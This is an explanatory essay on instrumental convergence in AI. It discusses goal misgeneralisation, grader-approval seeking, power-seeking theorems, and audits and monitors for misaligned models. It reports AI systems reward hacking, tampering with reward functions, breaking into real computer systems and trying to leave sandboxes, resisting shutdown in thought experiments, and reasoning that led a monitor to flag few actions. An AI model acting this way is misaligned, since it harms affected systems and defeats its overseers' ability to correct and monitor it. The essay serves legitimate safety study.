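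This reading also implies that a machine can protect itself without containing a separate "survival module". Someone who looked for one in the coffee robot might find only a map of the building, a score for delivered coffee, and a model in which the robot delivers nothing when it is off. Together these are enough to make it protect its switch, so failing to find a survival module would be no reason to trust the robot with its own switch. Researchers would learn more by finding out what the robot is optimising for and what it predicts will happen when the switch is off.

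### Can anyone tell the difference?

One objection is that an agent with no separate motive may behave exactly like an agent with a motive that is usually useful. If so, choosing between the descriptions would be a matter of taste.

Suppose one chess program chooses moves only by its chance of winning, while another also counts each pawn it keeps as worth two percentage points of that chance. If sacrificing a pawn raises the chance from 60% to 75%, both programs do it, because the gain is more than two points. If the sacrifice raises the chance only from 60% to 61%, the first program gives up the pawn and the second keeps it. To tell them apart, an observer needs positions where keeping the pawn reduces the chance of winning, but by less than the extra value the second program is suspected of placing on the pawn. Detecting a weaker motive requires positions with a smaller reduction, and no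 finite set of games can rule out every motive, however weak.

Yudkowsky replies that a separate motive would make the program worse at chess. If people could see it protecting pawns more than winning required, they could use that knowledge to choose better moves than it does. Modern chess programs are too strong for this, so from a human point of view they have no such bias. The reply works well for an agent that is much better than its observers at pursuing a known goal, though it shows only that any separate motive is too weak for the observers to notice. It does not apply to a mediocre agent, which might protect its pawns too much and lose more often.

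A motive too weak to notice during a task can still matter afterwards. Suppose the coffee robot values staying on one ten-thousandth as much as making a delivery. This motive almost never changes what the robot does while it is working. But once the coffee is on the desk and resisting shutdown has no downside, the motive alone determines whether the robot resists. The end of a task is therefore a good time to test for such a motive, provided the tester also removes any doubt the robot has about whether the delivery succeeded.

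The observer must also state the agent's goal before the test. Otherwise, if the robot resisted being switched off after its delivery, a defender of the claim could say that its real goal was to deliver coffee for ever, which made staying on useful. A defender with enough freedom to revise the goal could explain any behaviour without a separate motive, and the claim would predict nothing.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* raises the more basic objection that such arguments assume a single optimiser whose overriding goal determines everything else. People are not like this, since they eat without restraint when very hungry but remember their diets when less hungry. Yudkowsky claims, however, that if an agent is better than its observers at achieving some goal, they can mostly reason about it as if it calculated expected utilities, even if it does not do so internally. That answers the objection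 for highly capable agents with a stable goal, but is less helpful for a system whose goals change with its circumstances, because the observer no longer knows which utility function to put into the formula.

*An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) observes that the technical literature has studied how instrumental goals emerge and how to control them, but not what kind of thing they are. For some purposes, the answer may not matter. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) argues that the key question is whether people can reliably suppress or amplify the behaviour. But what suppresses it may depend on its source, as the different remedies for the coffee robot showed.

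The best argument for calling them predicted correlates is that it assumes less. An observer who knows that an agent pursues its goal well can already predict that it will usually keep itself from being switched off, and a survival motive adds nothing to that prediction. This is a good reason not to assume such a motive when little else is known about the agent, but it is weaker once someone knows how the agent came to be. Yudkowsky allows that some histories could produce an agent whose utility function contains a version of X, and he gives human curiosity as an example.

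## The case for calling them proxies

Many people enjoy reading about dinosaurs without expecting to use what they learn. A pure paperclip maximiser would value a fact only for the extra paperclips it could make by knowing it. Arbital traces the difference to how human abilities evolved. Our ancestors long learned by reinforcement, repeating whatever had worked before, and only later evolved the ability to plan. An animal that can't foresee the use of a fact can't seek it as a means to something else, but it can like new things, and that liking may help it survive. The liking remained after planning evolved, so people are curious even about things they have no practical reason to learn.

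Curiosity began as a useful means, and people came to want it for itself. Training could similarly lead an AI system to value staying on or gathering resources as ends in themselves. To show that a system has learned such a proxy, researchers need evidence of how training changed it. They could also treat the same behaviour as a sign of a hidden goal, but only with evidence that the behaviour and the goal usually occur together.

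### How a means becomes an end

The agent that went on collecting keys shows the process on a small scale. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained it with a method that has two parts. An "actor" chooses the actions, and a "critic" estimates how much reward is still to come. In outline, training can turn keys into a goal as follows:

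1. The agent wanders through a maze. Now and then it picks up a key, later reaches a chest, and earns a reward for opening it.
2. The critic learns that more reward usually follows when the agent holds a key. When the agent picks one up, the critic's estimate might rise from two chests to three.
3. Training makes the actor more likely to repeat actions that raise the estimate. Picking up a key therefore gets reinforced before any chest has opened.
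4. Chests are plentiful, so almost every key proves useful. The agent has little experience that would teach it to leave a key alone.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where opening each chest used up one key. They normally trained their agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps. They then tested this agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chests, which delayed its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys it already held, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

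*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a sharper contrast that helps show why training may not correct the error. Suppose one agent values only chests, while another values keys and chests equally. In a maze with 3 keys and 10 chests, both should collect 3 keys and open 3 chests, though the second may collect its keys too early. In a maze with 10 keys and 3 chests, the first agent needs only 3 keys, but the second has a reason to make long detours for the other 7. If nearly all the training mazes are of the first kind, the two agents get almost the same reward, so training does little to favour the first agent over the second.

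Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that provide more frequent feedback. Keys, for example, provide feedback earlier than chests do. Langosco and colleagues also cite earlier work by Singh and colleagues, who found that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more of the true reward when they train on a proxy for it. So learning to value a means isn't always a fault in training, but it becomes one when the means stops leading to the end.

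### Habit or goal?

The key collector's behaviour doesn't prove that it valued keys, since it might just have had a habit of walking towards any key it saw. To tell a goal from a habit, Langosco and colleagues compare how probable the agent's path would be if it were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be if it were following a fixed rule for reacting to what it sees. They use "goal misgeneralisation" for cases in which an agent earns little reward in new surroundings but the goal explains its path better than the rule does.

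They tested this on paths they constructed in a simple grid. One path led efficiently to the place where the goal used to be, and the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that it came from a goal-directed agent. Another wandered at random, and the probability was about 0.07. They didn't apply the calculation to the key collector, and they acknowledge that it soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

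Another of their experiments shows that a single system can contain more than one proxy. In a video game called CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved it, the agent usually ran past it to the end. The critic had learned to expect reward at the end wall, and gave its highest estimates when the agent was next to it. If the actor had learned the same proxy, the agent should have stopped there. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, which showed that the actor had learned to go right instead.

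A system trained to stay on could be divided in the same way. It might have a habit of avoiding shutdown although no part of it rates survival highly, or rate survival highly but have no habit of protecting it. A researcher who finds either the habit or the high rating can't assume that the other is there too.

### Whether broad training prevents it

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that such errors matter much for advanced systems. He accepts that a simple agent may come to value keys, but he expects such mistakes to become rarer and narrower as systems grow more capable and train on a wider range of situations, as happens with people. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would collect keys and ignore the chests, and it answered that this would be counterproductive because the game rewards opening chests. Thorstad adds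 that no known example of goal misgeneralisation comes close to the kind needed to support fears that AI will disempower humanity, and that many involve very simple systems.

The CoinRun results partly support him. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent did much better when they placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins anywhere. But the original agent had also trained on a huge variety of levels, with different obstacles and enemies, and going right led to the coin in all of them. Variety helped only when it separated the coin from the end of the level. Results also differed between games. An agent that learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze kept relying on the location until the researchers had spread the cheese over quite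 a large area.

This is a problem for Thorstad's reply when it is applied to the goals on the list. Suppose a system trains on 1,000 kinds of task. Yellow objects happen to mark success in 10 of them, while having more computing time helps in 900. Broad training will probably teach the system that yellow objects are usually irrelevant, but it will repeatedly reinforce acquiring computing time. Ngo and colleagues similarly expect wider training to remove many accidental links with reward, but they warn that many real tasks require resources, so training could consistently reinforce the goal of acquiring them. Because convergent instrumental goals help with so many tasks, they are among the proxies that varied training alone is least likely to remove.

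To remove such a proxy, training would have to include enough tasks in which acquiring resources or staying switched on doesn't help. For the coffee robot, these might be deliveries that go faster if it lets someone switch it off. In CoinRun, 2% of such tasks was enough, but nobody knows whether a similarly small share would be enough for a large model.

GPT-4o's answer about the keys is weaker evidence than Thorstad suggests, because it shows only that the model can identify the purpose of the game. Ngo and colleagues point out that a model doesn't acquire its goals by working out what its developers wanted. Training selects whatever earns reward, along with whatever is easy for the network to learn, so a model can describe the intended goal correctly and still act on a different one.

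### What language models have learned

The clearest recent evidence concerns graders' approval, where graders are the programs or people that score a model's answers in training. Approval is not on the list, but a language model could learn to value it the way an agent learns to value keys, because it always comes with reward.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, looked for this in several versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They took two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. One set of documents implied that graders preferred one style of computer code and OpenAI's leadership preferred another. The other set reversed the preferences. The researchers then asked both copies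 to write code and calculated the difference:

grader gap = rate of a style when graders prefer it − rate of the same style when graders oppose it

In both cases the other authority wants the opposite of what the graders want. If one copy uses the style in 70% of its programs and the other in 20%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the graders' favour. The comparison accounts for the possibility that the documents only made one style more familiar.

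The gap tended to grow from the early versions to the late ones. When the researchers set users against OpenAI's leadership and left graders out, the gap stayed close to zero. They also tested honesty with tasks a model could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. The late version's honesty depended far more on whether it believed graders rewarded honesty than the early version's did.

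Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models with known tendencies. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained the open model gpt-oss-120b to reward hack, or earn reward by cheating at a task. The retrained model's average gap on one coding measure was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

The result goes against the simplest version of Thorstad's reply, since o3 is a highly capable model with very broad training and its sensitivity to graders still increased. But it doesn't show that the model valued approval for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues note that a model might also seek approval to protect some other objective, for example by avoiding modification. The behaviour would then be goal preservation, and so a predicted correlate, but it would produce the same grader gap.

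An experiment at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, helps separate these explanations. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model, which they called Hacker-Opus, on 80 real training environments that they knew were open to cheating. In simulations, it attacked outside computer systems to steal an answer key and was willing to tamper with its own reward function. The model they started from never carried out unauthorised attacks.

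In its reasoning, Hacker-Opus expressed a strong wish to satisfy the grader or score highly. If it had wanted approval to protect a longer-term aim, it should also have cared about what happened after the task ended. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it did. This favours the view that approval had become a learned proxy, though the model could have had an aim that their tests missed.

They also found no evidence of self-preservation. So a large language model can learn to pursue a stand-in for what its developers wanted, by harmful means, without also learning to value its own survival in any way that shows up in tests. Thorstad could fairly cite this as support. The environments gave the model many opportunities to cheat, but it isn't clear that they often linked reward with avoiding shutdown, so the result is weak evidence about training that does.

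Other work suggests that learning to cheat doesn't always have such wide effects. In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned reward hacking also became misaligned in other ways. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the work with open models at the UK AI Security Institute and found some of the same effect. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports a case without the more extreme misalignment. It also notes that diverse safety training was one of three remedies that worked in Anthropic's original experiment.

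Thorstad's reply is more convincing if "broad" means training that deliberately includes the missing cases. Anthropic tried this after discovering four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests that a configuration error had connected to the internet. The company found that its model Mythos 5 had tended to dismiss evidence that would have required it to stop. Anthropic took a version saved midway through training and trained it with more tasks designed to teach limits, including impossible ones that rewarded only giving up. The median score for such biased reasoning fell from 6 to 2, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). The released Mythos 5, which had trained on fewer of these tasks, scored 4.

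That experiment tested persistence and self-serving reasoning, not survival. A similar experiment on survival would train two copies of a model on the same tasks and vary only whether being shut down ever helped complete them. If the copy that shutdown had never helped resisted shutdown more than the other once its task was over, that would be good evidence of a learned proxy.

### How evaluators score an indicator

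Evaluators can measure behaviour without deciding what caused it. The MACHIAVELLI benchmark (Pan et al., 2023) does this with 134 text adventure games containing more than half a million scenes. The player reads a scene, chooses from a short list of actions and earns points for reaching goals in the story. Language models labelled the scenes in advance, recording, for instance, whether an action gained the player money, social influence or physical power. The benchmark totals these gains over a game and compares them with those of a player that chooses at random, so a power score of 120 means 20% more power than random play. Other scores cover dishonesty and harm to other characters.

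Ngo and colleagues report that language models trained to maximise game points took the most power-seeking actions. This result reflects the games as well as the models. If a story rewards becoming king, a player that wants only points will try to gain power, and will score highly on power-seeking without valuing power.

Developers report newer measurements in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and risks. Some measurements come from the model's internal activity and others from its behaviour in staged situations. Højmark and colleagues cite an example of the first kind from the card for Claude Opus 4.8, where a monitor reading the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes.

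Anthropic's assessment of the four incidents shows how such a behavioural score is produced. One model acts as an auditor and simulates a situation, including the people and computer systems in it. The model under test responds, often over many steps. For biased reasoning, another model then reads the record and scores it from 1 to 10 against written criteria. Anthropic ran 12 situations five times each, giving 60 scores for every model version.

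In a separate test, the company counted how often a model took at least one "severely harmful" action, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outside system. It also tested how often models tried to escape a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, when they couldn't complete their task inside it. Both tests concern recklessness, but they rank the models differently.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
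|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Someone who saw only the sandbox test might conclude that Mythos 5.1 was not reckless, although it took a severely harmful action in a third of the other test's runs. If recklessness were a single trait that both tests measured well, the rankings should agree more closely. A score for self-preservation or power-seeking has the same weakness, because it depends on which situations the auditor creates and which actions the criteria include.

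Each score is direct evidence only of how often a model did certain things in those situations. Anthropic is cautious even about extending its rates to ordinary use, because the auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour and nobody knows how often models encounter similar conditions outside a test. Inferring a hidden goal from the same score requires still more evidence.

### An indicator in the reward function

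*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2020) describes a method that uses an indicator to change what an agent does. Designers can't list everything an agent might damage, so the method measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals, which is easier. A large change is a sign that the action may have harmful side effects.

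The agent receives its normal reward minus a penalty:

new reward = R(*s*, *a*) − (λ / scale) × Σ |Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) − Qᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

R(*s*, *a*) is the normal reward for taking action *a* in state *s*. Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) estimates how well the agent could achieve side goal *i* after that action, and Qᵢ(*s*, ∅) estimates how well it could do so after doing nothing. The vertical bars mean that gains count as well as losses. The scale keeps the numbers comparable, and designers choose λ to set how cautious the agent is.

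Suppose the coffee robot has three side goals, and after doing nothing it could achieve 10, 8 and 6 points on them. If it takes a master key from someone's desk, it could achieve 14, 12 and 6, a total change of 8. With λ set to 1, dividing by the original total of 24 gives a penalty of 8/24, or about 0.33. If it instead pushes over a cabinet and blocks a corridor, it could achieve 10, 2 and 6, and the penalty is 6/24, or 0.25. If either shortcut would add only 0.1 to the reward for the coffee, the robot does better by taking the ordinary route.

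The method also discourages the robot from disabling its off switch when someone is about to use it. Doing nothing would leave the robot unable to achieve any of its side goals, so disabling the switch would make a large difference to its ability to achieve them. Turner and colleagues found that their agents behaved cautiously in small grid worlds even when the side goals were random. This suggests that designers don't need to know in advance what the agent should protect.

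But the penalty measures changes in what the robot can do, which may not be what people care about. The robot could roll over a child's drawing without affecting any of its side goals, and it would receive no penalty. It would receive one for learning a new route through the building, although this harms nobody. It might also build a second machine to collect the master key while its own abilities stayed nearly the same. Building the second machine resembles the last step in Arbital's story about the shutdown patches.

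### Where indicators fail

The same three problems affect evaluation. A system can show the behaviour without having a harmful goal. During its incident, Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which it needed to register an email address. An evaluator could classify this as resource acquisition, but Anthropic found no evidence of any goal beyond the assigned exercise, which was to retrieve a piece of secret information. The model still caused real harm to companies while pursuing that task.

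A system can also have a harmful goal without showing the behaviour. Hacker-Opus appeared aligned in tests that had no obvious grader and offered no reward for misbehaving. Qi and colleagues report that ordinary behavioural tests gave very little sign of a problem. Højmark and colleagues warn that a model seeking approval may score especially well on alignment tests, because it tries to do whatever it thinks the tester wants.

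The third problem arises when developers train a model not to show the behaviour. Suppose 10% of models have a harmful goal. In a test, 60% of those models resist shutdown, and so do 20% of the harmless ones, because staying on helps with their task. The test is imperfect but useful, because the probability that a model has a harmful goal rises from 10% to 25% if it resists and falls to about 5% if it doesn't.

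Now suppose developers penalise resistance until only 2% of either group shows it. If the training hasn't changed any model's goal, the probability that a model has the harmful goal is still 10%, whether it passes or fails the test. The penalties could also have removed the harmful goal itself, in which case the better scores would reflect a real improvement. The evaluator can't tell from the scores alone which has happened.

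There are reasons to fear the worse outcome. Ngo and colleagues argue that because power-seeking often leads to results that earn reward, negative feedback on it could teach a model to seek power discreetly, or only where nobody is watching closely. Højmark and colleagues add that penalties may change only a model's beliefs about what graders reward. Training against an indicator could then create a learned proxy, since the model would have learned to look safe to its graders.

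### The evaluators' reply

A score can be useful to evaluators even if it doesn't reveal a motive. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know if the model took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of test runs, whatever the cause. Evaluators also use several methods to learn more than they could from a single score.

One test is to change the situation and see whether the behaviour changes. Anthropic restarted its models partway through the incidents and edited the evidence they were given. Opus 4.7 became much less likely to continue its attack when the evidence included clues that nobody had authorised it. Mythos 5 continued even after the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Both models had attacked real targets, so this difference showed only after the edits. Højmark and colleagues similarly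 vary what a model believes about its graders.

Evaluators can also test their methods on models whose faults they already know. Højmark and colleagues trained three models to favour a user, a grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, their measure correctly identified which one each model favoured. In January 2026 Anthropic reported on its *Alignment Science Blog* that its audits could catch models trained to sabotage the company overtly. It also announced an improved version of Petri, its automated auditing tool, with 70 new situations and changes that make it harder for a model to recognise a test.

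Success against overt sabotage doesn't guarantee success against a model that hides its aims. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed. It has since added tests with impossible tasks and mixed signals about whether a situation is real, and plans to add runs of thousands of steps. It also relies on monitors that can stop a model while it is acting, since no set of tests can cover every situation.

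Monitors can fail too. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the incident, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers showed the monitor only the inputs, actions and results, it flagged about 50%. Højmark and colleagues recommend auditing models throughout training, not only after release. Qi and colleagues think audits will also need new techniques, such as examining the network's internals, because a model like Hacker-Opus can behave well in most of the situations an evaluator thinks to create.

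## Which items on the list follow from optimisation

Yudkowsky proposed counting the goals that favour a strategy but relied on intuition instead of doing the count. Other writers have proved theorems about "most goals". They describe a decision mathematically, vary the goal, and work out how often each option is best. Their answers depend on how they vary the goal and on what they assume each option leads to.

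### A toy case

Suppose an agent can either stay on or shut down. If it stays on, it can move to state A, B or C and remain there. If it shuts down, it ends up in a fourth state, Off. Only these four states carry a reward. An observer who knows nothing about the agent's goal treats the four rewards as independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Ties then have probability zero, and each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. Staying on is best whenever A, B or C has the highest reward, so it is best with probability 3/4.

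Counting gives the same answer without any probabilities. Four different rewards, such as 9, 5, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. Off gets the 9 in 6 of these, and A, B or C gets it in the other 18. Staying on is therefore best for 18 of the 24 reward functions.

Staying on is more likely to be optimal than shutting down only because it leads to more than one outcome. If it led only to A, the probability would fall to 1/2. The probability also doesn't reflect how much better staying on is. A reward function that gives 9 to A and 8.9 to Off counts as much as one that gives 9 to A and 0 to Off, although an agent with the first would give up almost nothing to avoid shutdown.

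### Rewards that change places

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, two of whom also devised the penalty on side effects, extended this kind of count to Markov decision processes, the type of model Russell used for the coffee robot. They define the power of a state as how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over many possible goals:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

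R(*s*) is the reward for being in state *s*. V\*(*s*, γ) is the total reward the agent collects from *s* onwards if it follows the best policy for that reward function, and E averages over reward functions. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ. The formula subtracts R(*s*) because the agent is already in *s* and can't change that. The factor at the front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

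Suppose each reward in the toy case is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent in Off can only stay there, so the POWER of Off is 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that has stayed on can pick the best of three draws, which averages 3/4. POWER also depends on whether the agent can remain in the states it reaches. Turner and colleagues describe a state in which the agent can stay put or alternate with a neighbouring state, but can't remain in the neighbour. With γ at 1/2, the POWER of this state is about 0.61, between the 0.5 of a dead end and the 0.67 of a state that gives a free choice between two places to stay.

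These numbers depend on which goals the observer considers likely. If the observer is certain that only Off carries a reward, then Off has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues deal with this by relabelling, which lets states exchange rewards. Take a reward function that gives 9 to Off and 5, 3 and 1 to A, B and C. If Off exchanges rewards with A, B or C, staying on becomes best. Each reward function that favours Off therefore has three partners that favour staying on, and no two functions share a partner, so the 6 functions that favour Off are matched by 18 that favour staying on.

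Turner and colleagues call the complete set of relabelled versions of a reward function its orbit. In their terms, one option tends to be optimal over another if it is optimal under at least as many members of the orbit, whatever reward function the orbit started from.

One of Turner and colleagues' results covers every discount rate. Suppose the futures open to an agent after one action include a relabelled copy of all the futures open to it after another. Under some technical conditions, the action with more futures tends to be optimal and to lead to more POWER. This suggests, for example, that a robot in a room with a vase will tend not to break the vase immediately, since it would have fewer options afterwards. But the copy has to be exact, and they admit that few environments are so symmetrical.

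### Avoiding shutdown in Pac-Man

Their main theorem applies more widely, but only to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. For such an agent, only where it ends up matters, not the rewards it collects on the way. The theorem shows that it tends to end up in the larger of two sets of long-run possibilities, provided the larger set contains a relabelled copy of the smaller one.

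It follows that if the agent can reach at least three states where it could remain for ever, it tends not to settle in any particular one of them. A robot may pass through the middle of a room and still settle elsewhere, but it can't leave a shutdown state, so to settle anywhere else it has to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. In the position they show, going left kills the player and leads to a single "game over" state, while other directions lead to thousands of long-run possibilities. Most reward functions therefore make it best not to go left, although most of them don't resemble the game's real score.

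Turner and colleagues derive self-preservation without assuming that the agent values its own survival. Their derivation assumes that the agent acts optimally in a finite environment it can fully observe, and that it cannot leave shutdown once it is shut down. They expect their main conclusions to hold more generally, but have not proved this. They also conjecture, without proof, that agents who care enough about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

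An action that increases POWER can also be suboptimal for most goals, because POWER is an average over goals and a large gain under one can outweigh small losses under many. Suppose an agent that takes a detour loses 1 point under each of nine goals and gains 20 points under a tenth. The detour raises the average by 1.1 points, but the agent does better without it under nine of the ten goals. Turner and colleagues give an example of an environment in which seeking POWER is a detour for most reward functions.

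The vote also counts every relabelling equally, while developers choose reward functions deliberately, so the 18 out of 24 in the toy case doesn't mean that a developer has a 75% chance of building a machine that avoids shutdown. Turner and colleagues accept this point, but answer that designers might still find it hard to specify one of the reward functions that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

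### Resources in a divided world

Benson-Tilsen and Soares modelled resource acquisition in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016). As Tarsney describes it, the model divides the environment into regions, and the agent decides how to distribute its resources among them. Fixed rules determine how each region changes and how many new resources each allocation produces for the next step.

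An agent in such a world might exploit a region it doesn't care about. Suppose, for example, that its goal concerns only region 1 and it has 10 units to spend. If it first invests 4 units in region 2 and gets 12 back, it has 18 units for region 1, so it does better by exploiting region 2, whatever that does to anyone living there. If the investment returned only 3 units, the agent would have 9 left and should leave region 2 alone.

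So the conclusion depends on the rules for returns. Tarsney objects that a theorem with such specific assumptions gives limited support to Bostrom's claim, which covers a wide range of situations. He makes the same objection to Turner and colleagues, whose agents must maximise a sum of rewards over time.

### Power as a range of lotteries

Tarsney's own model assumes less about the environment. His agent moves through a decision tree, in which choices and chance events lead to one of a finite number of outcomes. Every complete strategy produces a lottery, which gives each outcome a probability. An agent in a more powerful position can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

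He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and that the observer knows almost nothing about what it wants. He expresses this ignorance as three conditions on the probabilities the observer assigns to utility functions. They must not change if two outcomes swap utilities, must not rule out any pattern of utilities, and must give zero probability to an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. Unlike the rewards in the toy case, the utilities don't have to be independent.

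Tarsney makes "a wider range" precise in several ways. Under one of these, inclusion, a position has more power than another if it offers every lottery the other offers and at least one more. He proves that a random agent is more likely to choose the more powerful position. No goal gives the agent a reason to prefer the smaller range, because the larger one contains all the same lotteries, and some goals are better served by a lottery that only the larger range contains. Agents with other goals are indifferent and choose at random. The probability of choosing the more powerful position is therefore above 1/2, but may be only slightly so.

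Interiority is a stricter condition, which requires the larger range to extend beyond the smaller one in every direction. Suppose one position gives each of three outcomes a probability of 1/3, while another lets the agent raise any one of them to 1/2 and leaves the other two at 1/4 each. Any agent that prefers one outcome to another can gain by raising the probability of its favourite. Tarsney proves that in such cases a random agent chooses the more powerful position with probability 1.

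In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow warns that power becomes useful by definition if it means the ability to pursue one's ends at no cost, which may make these results look too obvious to matter. Birthday candles that cost nothing are useful in the same sense, he argues, and nobody expects superintelligent machines to collect them. Tarsney agrees that his proofs are elementary, but answers that they also have implications for how much an agent would risk to gain power. In the example with three outcomes, suppose the agent values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0. Its expected utility is 1/3 in the weaker position and 1/2 in the stronger one, so it would accept up to a one in three risk of a worthless outcome to reach the stronger position. An agent that values two of the outcomes at 1 would accept a risk of only one in nine, because it has less to gain.

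### What this proves about the list

A destroyed agent can't affect anything, so destruction leaves it only one lottery. If a surviving agent could get that same lottery by doing nothing, then survival includes everything that destruction offers and usually more. Tarsney calls this assumption a modest idealisation, but it can fail. The coffee robot with a faster replacement can't get the quick delivery by staying on and doing nothing, because the replacement starts only when the robot stops. Neither option then includes the other, so the theorem doesn't apply.

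The argument for information is that an agent can always ignore what it learns. If it had five possible actions before reading a report, it still has all five afterwards, so free information never reduces its range of lotteries. Tarsney includes self-improvements that help an agent extract more information from the evidence it already has, so the argument also covers part of the self-improvement item on the list. It doesn't cover upgrades that take time or might go wrong, because those aren't free.

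Resources such as money, energy and computing power would extend an agent's range in every direction if they helped with every possible end. Tarsney considers this connection more tenuous than the others, since supposing that any resource is so general takes a good deal of idealisation. For example, extra energy would not help Yudkowsky's agent that wants paperclips made without it.

Goal preservation doesn't follow from these theorems. Tarsney assumes that the agent is certain its utilities will not change, so it never has to decide whether to protect them.

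### Why power has no complete ranking

Most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others, so neither option's range of possibilities contains the other's. Tarsney tries to compare such ranges by relabelling outcomes, much as Turner and colleagues relabel states, but finds that this guarantees less than it seems to.

Suppose one option gives outcomes X, Y and Z probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and a second lets the agent choose between a lottery with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and one with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. A random agent is equally likely to choose either option, even though the second seems to give more power because it contains a copy of the first with X and Y swapped, plus an extra lottery. Z has the same probability in every lottery, so an agent takes the first option if it prefers X to Y and the second if it prefers Y to X, and both preferences are equally likely.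 An option with a larger range of lotteries is more likely to be chosen than one with a smaller range if a relabelled copy of the smaller range fits inside the larger one with room to spare in every direction.

Tarsney proves that no score can both measure the power of every position and predict which one a random agent will tend to choose. In his counterexample, with three outcomes, the agent chooses between two kinds of control. It can eliminate one outcome, leaving the other two with probability 1/2 each, or raise the probability of one outcome to 3/5, leaving the others with 1/5 each.

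| Agent | Value of the three outcomes | Expected utility of eliminating one | Expected utility of boosting one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 4/5 |
| Hard to please | 1, 0, 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

The agent that is easy to please eliminates the one bad outcome, while the agent that is hard to please makes the one good outcome more likely. Tarsney's three conditions allow almost all agents to be of either kind, so the observer can't tell which option a random agent is more likely to choose.

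One natural score takes every possible set of outcomes, finds the highest probability the agent could give to each set, and averages these probabilities. The score is about 0.69 for eliminating and 0.65 for boosting. An observer who used this score to make predictions would be wrong about nearly every agent in a population that is hard to please. To do better, the observer would need to know something about how the agents got their goals.

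Absolute power avoids the difficulty, because an agent that can bring about any outcome with certainty can get its favourite, and no other position could be better for it. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore thinks that convergence predicts more about an agent with a good chance of such power than about one among many rivals. For an agent with many rivals, seeking power is risky and may rule out other things it wants, such as a quiet life.

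Even absolute power doesn't have to leave anyone else with less power. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so meek that they would accept any topping one of them suggested. Each of them has absolute power over the topping. He expects power to be at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't give way, but he doesn't prove it.

### Random desires with no bias towards survival

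Gallow also lets the goal vary at random but reaches a different list. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia, whose desires assign a number to every way the world might go. An observer has the same expectation of how much Sia likes each world, and considers a number above that expectation as likely as one equally far below it. The observer can't infer how much she likes one world from how much she likes another. Sia may care about what she does along the way as well as the result.

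Gallow counts one of Sia's *n* options as convergent if the probability that she chooses it is greater than 1/*n*. He finds three biases that meet this low standard.

Sia is biased towards options that leave less to chance. An option that is certain to produce one world is worth as much to her as that world, which may be a great deal or very little. An option that spreads its probability evenly over four worlds is worth the average of four independent desires, and high and low values tend to cancel out. If her desires follow normal distributions with the same spread, the value of the uncertain option varies half as much. When she has three or more options, the certain one is therefore more likely to be the best, and also more likely to be the worst. The effect can be small. In one of Gallow's illustrations, Sia's three options have probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29% of being the best.

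He thinks this bias does little to support the usual list. Sia may find it hard to predict what she would do after improving her own mind, so self-improvement could leave more to chance. If she is a highly disruptive agent, keeping her alive could also leave more to chance than destroying her.

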